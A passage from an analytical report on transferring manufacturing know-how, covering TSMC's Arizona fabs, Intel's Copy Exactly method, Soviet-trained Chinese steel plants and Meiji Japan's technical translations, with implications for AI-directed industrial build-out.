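Patel and colleagues point out that Arizona had an easy start. TSMC had been making 4 nm chips in volume in Taiwan for more than two years, so it had already found the best settings before it transferred them. Intel's "Copy Exactly" method of moving a process between factories takes this idea further. Most of the early Arizona chips were also small, at around 100 mm², while the lines in Tainan were making Nvidia graphics processors of close to 800 mm². The Arizona chips were mainly phone processors for Apple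 and chiplets that AMD joins into larger processors.

A simple model shows why size matters. Suppose that fatal defects, such as specks of dust, land on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* defects per square centimetre. A chip with area *A* then has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 100 mm² chip (1 cm²) has a yield of exp(−0.1), or about 90%. An 800 mm² chip from the same line has a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45%. In practice, defects tend to cluster, so the yield of large chips is somewhat higher than this, but still much lower than that of small chips.

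Comparing yields between fabs that make different chips can therefore be misleading. A fab with seven times as many defects, 0.7 per square centimetre, would still yield about 50% on the small chip, and so would appear better than the cleaner fab making the large one. Mistakes are also harder to see in the yield of small chips. If an inexperienced crew doubled the defects from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre, the small chip's yield would fall only to 82%, while the large chip's would fall to 20%.

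Cassidy said "comparable" fabs, so TSMC may have allowed for the size of the chips. In that case the lead would be impressive, because raising a small chip's yield from 90% to 94% requires cutting defects by about 40%, and the same cut would raise the large chip's yield from about 45% to above 60%. The City of Phoenix claims more modestly that Arizona's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, which is probably safer to rely on.

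The fab has since reached commercial scale. GeekRadar reports that it is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. A standard wafer holds about 600 chips of 100 mm², so at a 90% yield Apple's chips would require about 15,000 wafers a month, or fewer if many of them are smaller. AmCham Taiwan reported in 2022 that the fab's planned output was just over 20,000 wafers a month.

### Why the first fab was late

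A lack of know-how in construction and installation is the most plausible explanation for the delay. TSMC builds a fab in three phases: the shell, then the clean room and piping, then the hookup that connects each machine to its gases and power. Many chipmakers hire one general contractor for all of this. TSMC puts each part out to bid separately and directs the contractors itself, which saves time if they already know what it wants. Its Taiwanese contractors had learned this over about ten years of building fabs together, but American builders lacked that experience. Patel and colleagues found that TSMC brought three Taiwanese firms to Phoenix to work with two American ones.

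This is organisational know-how, and it makes Liu's explanation plausible even though TSMC had an interest in bringing workers from Taiwan. But Intel was also expanding in Arizona at the time and may have employed many of the local people who could install such equipment. Competition for skilled workers in one city could therefore have caused part of the delay, and the American building trade as a whole may have had more of this know-how than the delay suggests.

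The effect of the union dispute is difficult to separate from that of the Taiwanese technicians' work. The factory produced engineering wafers within about four months of the deal, as one would expect if the dispute had been holding back workers who already had the skills. But by then the technicians had also had several months to install machines and train people, so the timing fits both explanations, and both may be partly right.

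Permits also slowed the project. Patel and colleagues estimate that permitting takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where some approvals have time limits. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, has complained that the project had to establish some 18,000 rules. The permitting process probably lengthened the whole schedule, but it does not explain why the date slipped in mid-2023, after the machines had begun to arrive.

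TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but outsourced them in Phoenix to Linde, an industrial gas company. In 2025, after the fab had opened, an outage at Linde's facility sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million. The outage shows how much even a good process depends on outside suppliers. TSMC has not published the details, so the cause may have been inexperience or a broken part.

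Taiwan's nearby suppliers are a further advantage that TSMC could not take to Arizona. Cliff Hou, one of its senior executives, says that suppliers and partners are so close that the company's Taiwanese plants can get anything they need within an hour. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had no facilities in Arizona when Patel and colleagues wrote. If there is a problem with a chemical in Tainan, someone from the supplier can look at it the same day, which helps because the supplier has some of the knowledge needed to fix it.

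Chang stressed a different contrast. If a machine breaks at one in the morning, he said, Americans will fix it the next morning and Taiwanese engineers will fix it at two. The difference is in working hours, and AI and robots could match the Taiwanese engineers' availability without learning anything new about chips.

### How much depended on the people TSMC sent

By early 2024 the Arizona plant had some 2,200 employees, about half of whom had come from Taiwan. Two years earlier, AmCham Taiwan had reported that about 300 Taiwanese employees were preparing to move there, though they may have been only the first group. TSMC also trained 600 Americans for a year or more.

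Arizona therefore shows that know-how can be moved overseas when the people who have it move too, but not how well the Americans could have run the fab by themselves. By their own account, they had little practice, and the Taiwanese staff did much of the important work. The laser builders in Collins's study succeeded only after contact with somebody who had built one, and TSMC similarly brought about a thousand experienced people to Phoenix.

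TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, so it can lend a thousand to one fab. A rapid build-out would be harder to staff. Suppose that every fab, old or new, needs experienced people for half its staff, and that a novice takes 18 months to become experienced. The number of experienced people, and therefore of fabs, could then double at most every 18 months. That is slower than Binder's doubling time of 10.5 to 15 months. Patel and colleagues mention a real case of this limit: a rumoured TSMC fab in the United Arab Emirates might have disrupted the Arizona plans, because only a limited number of Taiwanese engineers can start up a foreign plant.

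An AI that had learned to run a fab could be copied, which would loosen this limit. Most of the staff's work is diagnosis and coordination, which suits an AI better than manual work does. But a fab's owner would first have to let the AI learn there, and TSMC guards its process so closely that it took away trainees' smartphones at the door.

### Later fabs in Arizona

The second fab tests whether TSMC has become faster at building in Arizona. It will make 3 nm chips, which are more advanced than the first fab's.

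| Milestone | First fab (4 nm) | Second fab (3 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC announces the fab | May 2020 | Late 2022 |
| Original target for production | 2024 | 2026 |
| Latest target after delays | 2025 | 2028 |
| First machines arrive | December 2022 | Autumn 2026 |
| Volume production | Late 2024 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |

In January, Wei decided to move production at Fab 2 forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected the machines to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, confirms that installation had begun and gives the third quarter of 2027 as the new date.

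If TSMC keeps to this schedule, the second fab will go from its first machines to volume production in about a year, compared with two years for the first. That would be a large improvement in the work that caused the 2023 delay. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the second fab's building was finished before its machines arrived, while the first fab was still under construction long after its ceremony.

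The project as a whole has not become faster. The second fab will have taken more than four and a half years from announcement to volume production, slightly longer than the first. Some of the slowness was probably deliberate. Wei said in January that American customers had pressed TSMC to speed up, and he told analysts in July that the schedule for its newer Arizona investments would depend on the market.

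TSMC expects to reach volume production much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, at most 21 months later. The company may have prepared the site before the announcement, and the date is still only a plan. Even so, the process is the same in both places, and slow permits alone can't explain the difference between 21 months and the more than four and a half years in Arizona.

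TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, suggests that fast construction abroad is possible. Work there started about a year later than in Phoenix, but with strong government support and crews working around the clock, it took roughly two years, and the plant opened in February 2024. However, the plant makes older and simpler chips, and Patel and colleagues date its high-volume production to 2025. The Arizona fab opened later but reached high-volume production at least as early.

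These building times matter for forecasts of AI-driven growth. The first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. If TSMC spent its money evenly over that period, the average dollar was spent about 21 months before volume production began. That is much longer than the one-year lag in the slowest of Binder's cases in the table above.

The first fab recovered from the gas outage, and by July 2026 Chen described it as contributing to TSMC's profits. Making chips there is still expensive. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, forecast that new overseas fabs would lower the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. In October he estimated the effect for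 2026 at nearly 2 points, in a year when the overall margin was about 66%. These figures include Japan and other sites as well as Arizona. As at WaferTech, TSMC has been able to make chips abroad, but not as cheaply as at home.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on December 4, 2026. At the ceremony, President Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, but Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) quotes the company's correction that it remains $265 billion. TSMC has not given a production date for the fifth fab. It intends to bring A14, the process generation after 2 nm, to Arizona eventually. Wei said in July that even TSMC now needs five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the capacity and ramp it up, and that there are no shortcuts.

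Elon Musk's planned chip plant, Terafab, may let a different kind of newcomer try. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity. Zhang reports that Wei was open to various forms of cooperation but insisted that TSMC run the factory.

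## Intel's "Copy Exactly" method of moving a process between factories

TSMC sent experienced people to make its process work in Arizona, while the American chipmaker Intel has relied more on making its factories alike. Under Copy Exactly, a method Intel adopted around 1991, engineers equipping a new fab reproduce everything about an existing one that might affect the chips, down to the number of bends in a pipe. They don't need to know which of these details matter or why.

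### How improvements lowered the yield

Intel works out each new process in a development fab and then moves it to several production fabs. Chipmakers then named each generation of processes after the rough size of a chip's smallest features, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). When Intel moved its 1.5-micron process, a small group of experts ran the transfer with few rules. They could choose newer machines, switch suppliers or alter the settings, because Intel had to requalify its products anyway. There were few enough variables that they could find the cause if something went wrong.

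This worked less well at 1 micron. The first production fab roughly matched the development fab at first, but the two diverged towards the end of the second year. Staff at two further fabs, which already ran other processes, changed the new process to suit their own equipment and methods, and task forces then spent several months raising the yield. At 0.8 microns, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and it took about a year to reach equal yields. In effect, each site was repeating the same learning curve. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (1998), the Intel engineer Gasser blamed "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output at 1 micron.

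Most of the changes were probably sensible on their own. But as features shrank, conditions that engineers had safely ignored, such as barometric pressure and the temperature of the rinse water, began to affect the chips. In one case the length of a hose that cooled an electrode had a catastrophic effect. As with the long lead in Collins's laser, nobody recognised that the hose's length mattered until it caused trouble.

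Changing many things at once also made faults much harder to trace. If any two differences between a new fab and the old one might interact to cause a fault, there is only one pair to consider when the fabs differ in two ways, but there are 780 pairs when they differ in 40.

### What Intel copied and how it checked

Copy Exactly, which Intel first used for its 0.5-micron process, reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process or how people ran it, unless copying was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming competitive benefit. Fabs in Europe, for example, needed an exception because mains electricity there differs in voltage and frequency from the American supply.

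Intel gave its engineers a list of questions and answers to settle doubtful cases. One question was whether a different pump, with fewer bends in its vacuum line, would be acceptable if the pressure was the same. The answer was no, because the two arrangements might match under ideal conditions but behave differently as the pump aged or just after it started.

Engineers then measured whether the copy had worked, at four levels:

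| Level | What they compared |
|---|---|
| Physical inputs | Gas flows, temperatures, pressures, electrical power, pipe diameters, software versions |
| Result of each step | Thickness, electrical resistance and composition of the films |
| Groups of steps | Performance of simple test structures, such as capacitors and winding metal lines |
| Finished product | Characteristics of the actual chips |

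The engineers applied statistical tests at each level before moving to the next. If the films came out too thick although all the inputs appeared to match, somebody had overlooked an input, and the engineers had to find it. They were not allowed to correct the thickness by adjusting something else, because the adjustment might disturb a property that nobody was measuring. Similarly, workers in the casting plant could hide a fault in the release agent by pouring hotter metal. The surface might then pass inspection, but hotter aluminium absorbs more gas, which can leave holes inside.

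A control board had to approve every change, starting before the transfer began. Anyone could propose an improvement, but all sites had to adopt it together, normally within a week. Even the first machine of each type in a new fab counted as a change. Engineers filled out a form describing how it differed from the original, what could go wrong and how they would correct it, and managers reviewed the form. Both fabs used one set of instructions, and engineers from both inspected both sites.

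Copy Exactly also applied to suppliers, who had to introduce improvements in the development fab first. According to WikiChip, an online reference work on chips, Intel had to approve the first example of a supplier's part, and the supplier could not modify the part after that. Yearly audits checked that nothing had changed.

### The results Intel reported

Intel opened two new factories for its 0.5-micron process, and both matched the development fab's yield. All three then improved together, because each site could directly adopt an improvement that worked at another. By the 0.25-micron generation, Intel regarded it as routine for a new factory to match the established yield from its first trial wafer.

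Engineers working on Intel's 0.5-micron process found a subtle defect in the chips' metal lines. Because Copy Exactly had kept the factories nearly identical, they had to check only the approved exceptions and look for copying errors. They narrowed the search to two variables, and within a week an experiment on test wafers traced the defect to a typing error in a process setting. Intel estimated that finding the error would have taken many weeks under the old approach.

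The overall improvement is harder to attribute to copying. Intel was comparing different generations of chips, so its engineers may also have benefited from better machines and more experience of opening fabs. The people who reported the improvement had also helped to introduce the method. But the typing error supports their explanation, because it shows how copying made one fault easier to find.

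Copy Exactly still relied on contact between people. Joint teams from the different sites managed the process, and during the inspections engineers visited each other's fabs, where they could notice details that the instructions omitted. In 2025 DIGITIMES reported that Intel was still transferring expertise from its fabs in Ireland to those in Arizona and Oregon to keep its operations consistent. Intel's results therefore don't show that an outsider could have succeeded with only identical machines and the manual.

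### When it pays to freeze a process

A factory that freezes its process forgoes better machines and settings. The operations researchers Terwiesch and Xu (2004) modeled this trade-off mathematically in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, with some support from the Intel Foundation. They distinguish between learning to run the current process properly and changing to a better one. They compare this to learning the piano, where a player who moves on to a harder piece has more potential but sounds worse at first.

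In the model, a plant's knowledge of its current process is *x*, and it changes over time according to

d*x*/d*t* = *αv* − *βq*

Here *v* is the effort the plant puts into learning, and *q* is the rate at which it changes the process. The constant *α* measures how quickly effort produces knowledge, and *β* measures how much knowledge each change makes obsolete. Knowledge raises the yield, while process changes reduce the cost per unit started. The cost of a good unit is the cost per unit started divided by the yield.

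Suppose starting a chip costs $20, and a new machine would cut this to $18 but would initially raise the failure rate by a fifth. In the yield formula that Terwiesch and Xu use for their examples, a given loss of knowledge always raises the failure rate by the same proportion. The machine's immediate effect therefore depends heavily on the current yield.

| Yield before the change | Yield just after | Cost per good chip before | Cost per good chip just after |
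|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | $50.00 | $64.29 |
| 67% | 60% | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 90% | 88% | $22.22 | $20.45 |

A plant with a 90% yield benefits from the new machine immediately. If the yield is 40%, the same machine raises the cost of a good chip by more than a quarter, and the plant would do better to learn its existing process first. The change could still pay off, but only if the product sells for long enough after the yield recovers.

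Terwiesch and Xu found that five conditions favour freezing the process: staff understand it poorly at the start, they have difficulty improving it, it reacts badly to small changes, the product has a short life, or demand is growing steeply. When a product has a short life, a few months of low yield waste much of its sales period, and when demand is growing steeply, lost output is especially expensive. Under some of these conditions, it is best to delay changes even if they cost nothing to make.

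In one of their examples, the product sells for ten periods and the yield starts at about 33%. The best policy is to make changes from the start and increase their pace for three periods. If the yield instead starts at about 10%, the plant should make no changes for the first two periods and put a lot of effort into learning. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to Intel's fabs, so they can't be used to work out how many months a real freeze should last.

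A rapid industrial build-out would meet several of the conditions, since many plants would be new and demand for their output would be rising fast. An AI that kept tuning the settings of a poorly understood plant could therefore do harm even if each adjustment was sound. Human engineers also want to modify processes, particularly during ramp-up, according to Chris McDonald, an Intel manager whose account Terwiesch and Xu use.

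### How chipmakers have loosened the rule

Most of Intel's competitors knew about Copy Exactly but preferred to change their processes faster. By 2000, a marketing director at an equipment maker was complaining that the method left Intel using some of the most outdated machines in the business. In *Intel's IDM 2.0*, a 2021 analysis for the industry site SemiWiki, Jones called the method a double-edged sword. It helped initial yields, but Intel was still adding capacity in 2020 for a 14 nm process developed around 2012, and a new fab copied exactly from the original would miss years of improvements in the tools.

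Intel had by then lost its technical lead to TSMC, though Copy Exactly was probably not the main reason. Jones mostly blames Intel for attempting overambitious increases in component density and misjudging when extreme ultraviolet lithography would be ready. Both problems concern the development of new processes, while Copy Exactly was meant for moving existing ones between factories.

A process engineer made a more specific criticism in *Intel's new CEO explores big shift in chip manufacturing business*, a 2025 discussion on SemiWiki's forum. The engineer thought that a new fab needed a fixed target during ramp-up, but that Intel had taken the rule so far that it had become a "straight jacket". The development group decided what the production fabs could change until it moved on to its next process, so improvement was slower than at TSMC. Under Intel's original, more flexible plan, engineers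 in the production fabs were to lead improvements once production was stable and in high volume, and fabs could test new ideas at one site before spreading them. If the forum account is right, Intel kept the freeze longer than the trade-off justified.

Intel has since begun to move away from strict copying. ServeTheHome's *Intel Foundry Direct Connect 2025 Make or Break Time for Intel* reports that Intel described having to "evolve from copy exact" for processes that use extreme ultraviolet light. Converge Digest's *Intel Showcases 18A and 14A Progress Advanced Packaging Innovations*, on Intel's plans to make chips for other firms, describes a shift to an "agile, quality-driven" approach. Neither account explains which rules Intel has dropped, so the company may still copy most details when it first equips a fab.

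Its latest process, 18A, offers little evidence on whether the change has helped. In April 2025 Intel said that volume production would begin in Oregon while Arizona ramped up later that year. By November 2026 the yield had reached 70%, according to *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026). Yield also depends on process design, chip size and staff skill, so that figure can't show what looser copying contributed.

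Other chipmakers have tried to match fabs without making them identical. In 2014 Samsung and GLOBALFOUNDRIES announced that they would offer the same 14 nm process at fabs in South Korea, Texas and New York (*Samsung GLOBALFOUNDRIES Forge Strategic Collaboration*). A forum thread on the deal, *Samsung and GLOBALFOUNDRIES announce 14nm collaboration*, quotes their plan for a "copy-smart" approach. They would coordinate materials, settings and tools, and regularly make the same test chips at each site to check that the results agreed. This approach relies more on measuring results than Copy Exactly does, so the test chips must reveal any difference that matters. The announcement describes the firms' plans and doesn't show how closely the fabs matched.

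### Building without an original

Copy Exactly suggests that Intel, a leading manufacturer, did not fully know what made its own process work. Intel had designed the process, kept all the records and employed the people who ran it, but it still considered copying a bend in a pipe safer than trusting anyone's opinion that the bend didn't matter. A newcomer with only the published literature would know far less.

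The long list of copied details, however, makes Intel seem more ignorant than it was. Copying a pipe is easy, while proving that its shape doesn't matter could take weeks of experiments, so it made sense to copy many details that were probably irrelevant. There are far fewer examples of small differences that caused trouble.

Copy Exactly is encouraging for AI-directed scale-up because Intel could move a process without first working out which details mattered. The work consisted largely of recording details, comparing measurements and holding back from making improvements, all of which should suit an AI. If the AI in the casting plant also owned the rival's factory, it could copy the water supply along with the machines and might never need to discover that the water mattered.

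Even then, engineers can't copy a site's weather or altitude, so they must control the effects or measure whether they matter. Identical plants also make it hard to learn which conditions are important. If every casting plant uses the same water, comparing their records won't show its effect, and all of them could fail together when the supply changes. An AI could reduce this risk by varying one condition at only one plant.

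A builder without access to a working plant has a harder problem, because it can buy a rival's pump housing or chip and measure the finished product, but it can't see the inputs or the results of the intermediate steps. If its own product turns out worse, it doesn't know where in the process to look, whereas Intel's engineers could compare the two fabs step by step until they found the discrepancy.

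Such a builder has to develop the process itself, and Intel warned against using Copy Exactly for development because its discipline would stifle invention. Terwiesch and Xu also modelled a pilot plant, a small facility for developing a process before commercial production. Because its output doesn't have to earn money, its staff can generally learn and make changes at a steady pace, without an initial freeze. In a commercial plant, experiments compete with production for the same machines, a trade-off that Terwiesch and Bohn (2001) analyse in *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*.

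An AI with no working plant to copy should therefore experiment in a pilot plant until the yield is good, then freeze the process and copy it. Most of the expansion would have to wait until the pilot plant succeeded. Starting all the plants at once would avoid that wait only if the design already worked; otherwise every site would have the same faults. Buying a working plant, with the right to inspect and measure everything in it, could avoid much of the delay.

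## Soviet-built plants in China and translated manuals in Meiji Japan

When Intel moved a process, it sent machines, documents and people together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Two older episodes come closer to separating their effects. In the 1950s the Soviet Union delivered modern machinery to many Chinese steel plants but trained the staff at only some of them. In Japan's Meiji period (1868–1912), the government paid for translations of Western technical books on a scale that no other late-industrialising country matched. Economists have used these episodes to estimate the effects of training and translated technical books.

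### An alliance that ended early

China's new communist government wanted heavy industry but lacked the expertise to build it. In a series of agreements in the 1950s, the Soviet Union committed to building copies of whole Soviet factories in China. People still call them the 156 Projects, although the final number was 139. They cost the equivalent of about 45% of China's 1949 GDP. China had Soviet help with the copying, at least for a while, unlike countries that have copied foreign aircraft without permission.

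Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed 304 steel plants from 20 of these projects until 2000. Each plant was due to receive Soviet machinery and blueprints, along with Soviet experts for about three years. The experts would teach engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and the organisation of production, teach supervisors planning and statistical quality control, and teach technicians to run the new machines. In the meantime, all the plants used old Chinese equipment.

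Nearly everything arrived late, because Soviet factories lacked the capacity to make so much machinery, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed some of what they made. Some of the machinery was so new that the Soviet experts first had to learn to run it, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. The alliance was also breaking down over politics and ideology, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither.

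Three plants meant to duplicate the Red October plant in Volgograd ended up in different groups, largely through bad luck. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan and nobody replaced it. The experts reached China in 1958 and trained the workers at Baotou, but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. Gardner Clark, who studied the Soviet and Chinese steel industries for decades, described all three plants after a visit in the early 1960s.

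| Plant | What it received | What Clark found |
|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Machines and training | Systematic quality control and high-quality steel |
| Tangshan | Machines only | Modern equipment, but workers copying Soviet designs without thinking, many flaws and enormous scrap |
| Taiyuan | Neither | Impressive from a distance, with equipment like that of a 1930s factory inside |

### What the training added

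For the first two years, plants that had received only new machines did not produce clearly more steel than plants still using the old equipment. Their lead grew to 12% by the seventh year, then shrank, and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Training raised output by a further 7.9% within two years, 19.1% within 20 years and 48.7% after 40 years. The trained plants did not have significantly more workers, iron or coke, so they were producing more from similar inputs.

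Some of the trained plants' distinctive practices were simple. The Soviet experts introduced a sampling routine that cut the time to determine the composition of molten metal from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while they were still making it. The experts also taught regular maintenance and had each outgoing shift inspect the machines and hand them over in good condition. Five years after the transfer, trained plants were scrapping about 7% less steel than untrained plants with the same machines, and after 20 years about 16% less. They also lost less time to breakdowns.

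The gap kept widening because the Soviet machines became outdated. By the late 1960s, steelmakers elsewhere were blowing oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and casting steel continuously instead of pouring it into separate moulds. Trained plants were much more likely to adopt both methods, while plants with only Soviet machines adopted them no more often than plants that had received nothing. The trained plants also opened technical schools and research laboratories, and some taught staff from related plants. Giorcelli and Li found that suppliers and customers of trained plants became about 19% more productive than those of plants with only machines.

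The 40-year figure therefore reflects decades of later learning and investment, as well as what the Soviet experts taught in three years. For an industrial build-out that might take only a few years, the 7.9% after two years is more relevant.

### Checking the comparison

If bad luck decided which plants missed out, the three groups should have been alike beforehand, and in the recorded data they were. They were due to receive equipment of similar value at similar dates and were about equally close to coal. Each plant had around 3,500 employees, including some 370 engineers. The results barely change when Giorcelli and Li account for which Soviet factory each plant was modeled on, or when they leave out Manchuria, where Japan had built factories before the war.

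Some of the figures look odd. The planned equipment varied enormously in value, yet in the year before the transfer the plants' output typically differed by only about 3%. Giorcelli and Li suggest that the plants performed similarly because they shared the same old equipment. Managers may instead have reported whatever the plan required, although industry peers checked these reports and customers could have noticed missing steel. The same table puts average output at about 600 million tons per plant, roughly a third of the world's current annual steel output, so the units must be wrong. This would not alter the percentages if the error affected every plant equally.

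The evidence on earlier trends is also hard to interpret. Giorcelli and Li report that the groups moved in parallel for five years before the transfer. But the average steel project started only in 1955 and was due to receive its machinery in 1957, so most plants can't have been producing for long by then.

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2021), an earlier version of the study, described two types of project: "basic" ones, which were to receive only machines, and "advanced" ones, which were to receive training as well. It compared each type with delayed projects of the same type. In the 2026 version, every plant was due to receive both machines and training. If the earlier description is right, planners had already decided that some plants would go without training, possibly for reasons that also affected later performance. In the 2021 version, the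 productivity gain from machines alone peaked at 23.2% and lasted almost 30 years; in the 2026 version, it peaked at 7% and was gone after 20 years. Both versions found that the benefit of machines alone faded and the benefit of training lasted.

The government does not seem to have favoured the trained plants afterwards. They received no more raw materials, loans or new roads than the others, and their local politicians were no more experienced. But the experts had brought technical data and product designs as well as skills, and they took their materials with them when they left. Plants the experts never reached may have lacked documents as well as teachers. The estimated effect of training therefore includes everything the experts brought, some of which could have been written in a manual.

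The direction of the result is still credible, though the exact percentages are less so. Scrap, breakdowns and rejected deliveries all fell as output rose, and the records of new technology came from separate archives.

### Japan builds a technical library

In 1870 someone who read only Japanese could learn very little about modern industry. For *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025), Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages on technology, industry, applied science, commerce and agriculture. English, French, German and Italian accounted for 84% of the technical books available in 1870, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

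Japanese at first had no words for steam engines or railways, and different translators might have invented different ones. The government therefore set up an institute to produce English–Japanese dictionaries, the first of which appeared in 1862. Translators formed new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". Among translators of technical books from 1870 to 1885 whose careers Juhász and colleagues could trace, 74% worked for the government. The national library held 706 technical books in Japanese in 1880 and 2,823 in 1890.

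Before the dictionaries were available, even a single book could be hard to read. A feudal lord who wanted a cotton mill showed his adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, an English book on spinning. Ishikawa could read Dutch but not English, so the lord had the book translated into Dutch. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Ishikawa's appointment. Juhász and colleagues attribute the delay to the indirect translation, but the translation into Dutch took only one of those years.

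Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883, then rose to around 60% by 1896. The rise began soon after technical books became common, but Japan was also changing in many other ways, so Juhász and colleagues looked for more specific evidence that the books had helped.

### Which industries had the most to learn

If written knowledge mattered, the industries with the most to gain from it should have grown fastest. To identify them, Juhász and colleagues collected 460 English technical books covering industries from yarn to charcoal, along with short descriptions of British patents issued between 1780 and 1852. They counted the words and two-word phrases in each industry's manuals and in the patents, giving less weight to terms that appear everywhere. This produced a list of numbers *M* for the industry and another list *P* for the patents, which they compared using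 the formula

relevance = (*M* · *P*) / (|*M*| × |*P*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two numbers for each term and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for the overall size of the lists. The score is 1 if the manuals and patents use the same terms in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no terms in common. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, because its manuals and patents were both full of spinning terms. Charcoal scored about 0.007.

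In Japan, exports from an industry with a score one standard deviation higher grew about 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and 1905–1910. Its productivity grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster, which adds up to about 35% over 25 years. Juhász and colleagues inferred productivity from trade patterns because they lacked suitable factory records.

The timing supports this explanation. Between 1875 and 1880, when Japan still had few technical books, exports grew more slowly in the industries with the most to learn. The relationship reversed around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895. The pattern holds without textiles, or if American patents replace the British ones.

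The comparison with other countries is less convincing than it first seems, because the strong positive effect appears only in Japan. Juhász and colleagues report that industries with high scores also did better in countries that spoke one of the four main technical languages, but only relative to other countries, where such industries fell behind. For countries that spoke those languages, the two estimates add up to an export effect close to zero, compared with 12 percentage points in Japan. The theory could still be right, because these countries had probably adopted much of the technology already.

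The score comes entirely from English-language sources, so it doesn't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate, and translators who favoured industries that were already growing could not have distorted it. For the same reason, it doesn't show that Japanese yarn makers had more books than charcoal burners, or that they read them. Anything else that made British technology easier to use would also have helped the industries with high scores.

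### Foreign teachers and imported machines

Japan also spent heavily on teachers. The government hired about 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who worked for an average of four years. A purchasing agent for the previous government had already argued that Japan should bring home an instructor, "a live machine", with each actual machine. The Imperial College of Engineering, which opened under the Scottish engineer Henry Dyer, taught in English from British manuals. Technical students also did long internships in mines and other companies. Other Japanese went abroad to study, including about a hundred officials and students on a two-year mission that began in 1871.

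These teachers would have helped the industries that relied most on British technology, just as books would. Juhász and colleagues point out that the hiring of foreigners peaked by about 1875, long before manufacturing took off. But the foreigners' students would have needed years to graduate, gain experience and reach positions of influence in factories. One would therefore expect a delay until around 1890 from teaching as well.

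There is some evidence that books could substitute for foreign teachers. According to the historian Ruselle Meade, whom Juhász and colleagues cite, industry and training schools tended to use translated works where foreigners were not teaching. Foreign instructors spent more than half their time at educational institutions or at the ministries building railways, telegraphs and other public works. Few can have been available to private mills, so books probably helped Japan make the most of a limited number of teachers.

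The books were also most useful to people who had the right machines. Several large cotton mills ran schools for their male workers, where the textbooks were mainly translations of catalogues and instructions from Platt Brothers, the English maker of spinning machinery. A trainee could read how to adjust a roller, try it, and see whether the thread broke. Buyers of imported machines also need less know-how, since a mill can use a spinning frame without knowing how its maker chose the gears.

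The economist Serguey Braguinsky, whose work Juhász and colleagues also discuss, found that in the 1890s, Japanese cotton mills with at least one college-educated engineer were more productive than those without one. These mills also mixed their cotton differently and used more machinery per worker. The engineers would have studied technical manuals, but they may also have had practical training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two either.

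### What a well-read newcomer would still lack

The Chinese and Japanese results are consistent, because neither country relied on reading alone. Japan had teachers and machines as well as books. In China, plants without training fell behind even though they had Soviet blueprints and the country was building its own technical library. Juhász and colleagues count about 1,000 technical books in Chinese in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, and Chinese publishers were translating many Russian textbooks.

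Juhász and colleagues conclude that written knowledge may have been necessary for industrialisation but was not sufficient. They attribute China's slow growth despite these books to Mao's policies, including the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. Those policies may explain why the country as a whole stayed poor, but they do less to explain the gap between the steel plants, since plants with and without training went through the same upheavals.

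An AI that has read everything starts roughly where Japan stood in 1890, with a large technical library and the ability to understand it. It can also produce a manual in any worker's language, which would have helped TSMC's American trainees in Tainan a lot. But Japan grew rapidly because it gained access to books it had lacked, and an AI that already has the books can't repeat that gain. Japan was also catching up with technology that was often decades old and that British authors had described at length. Much less has been published about the latest chip-making processes.

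The Chinese case is more encouraging for AI-directed scale-up than it may appear, because much of what the Soviet experts taught is now in textbooks. In 1957 fewer than 35% of the engineers and technical staff in Chinese factories had any education beyond technical middle school. An AI would already know the physics, the sampling methods and the reasons for regular maintenance, and could explain them to every shift, but it would lack experience of the particular furnace. The Soviet experts also lacked this experience at first, even though their country had designed the furnace, and had to learn to run it before they could teach anyone.

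Even if an AI could supply none of what the experts provided, the lasting loss would be moderate. The 19.1% gap after 20 years means plants without training made about 16% less steel than trained plants. If the whole economy in Binder's simplest model produced 16% less with the same equipment, the doubling time would rise from about 15 months to about 18. A newcomer would probably do worse, since the Chinese plants already had engineers and some experience with older furnaces. Mistakes are also easier to fix in steelmaking than in chipmaking, because workers can melt down a bad batch of steel and try again.

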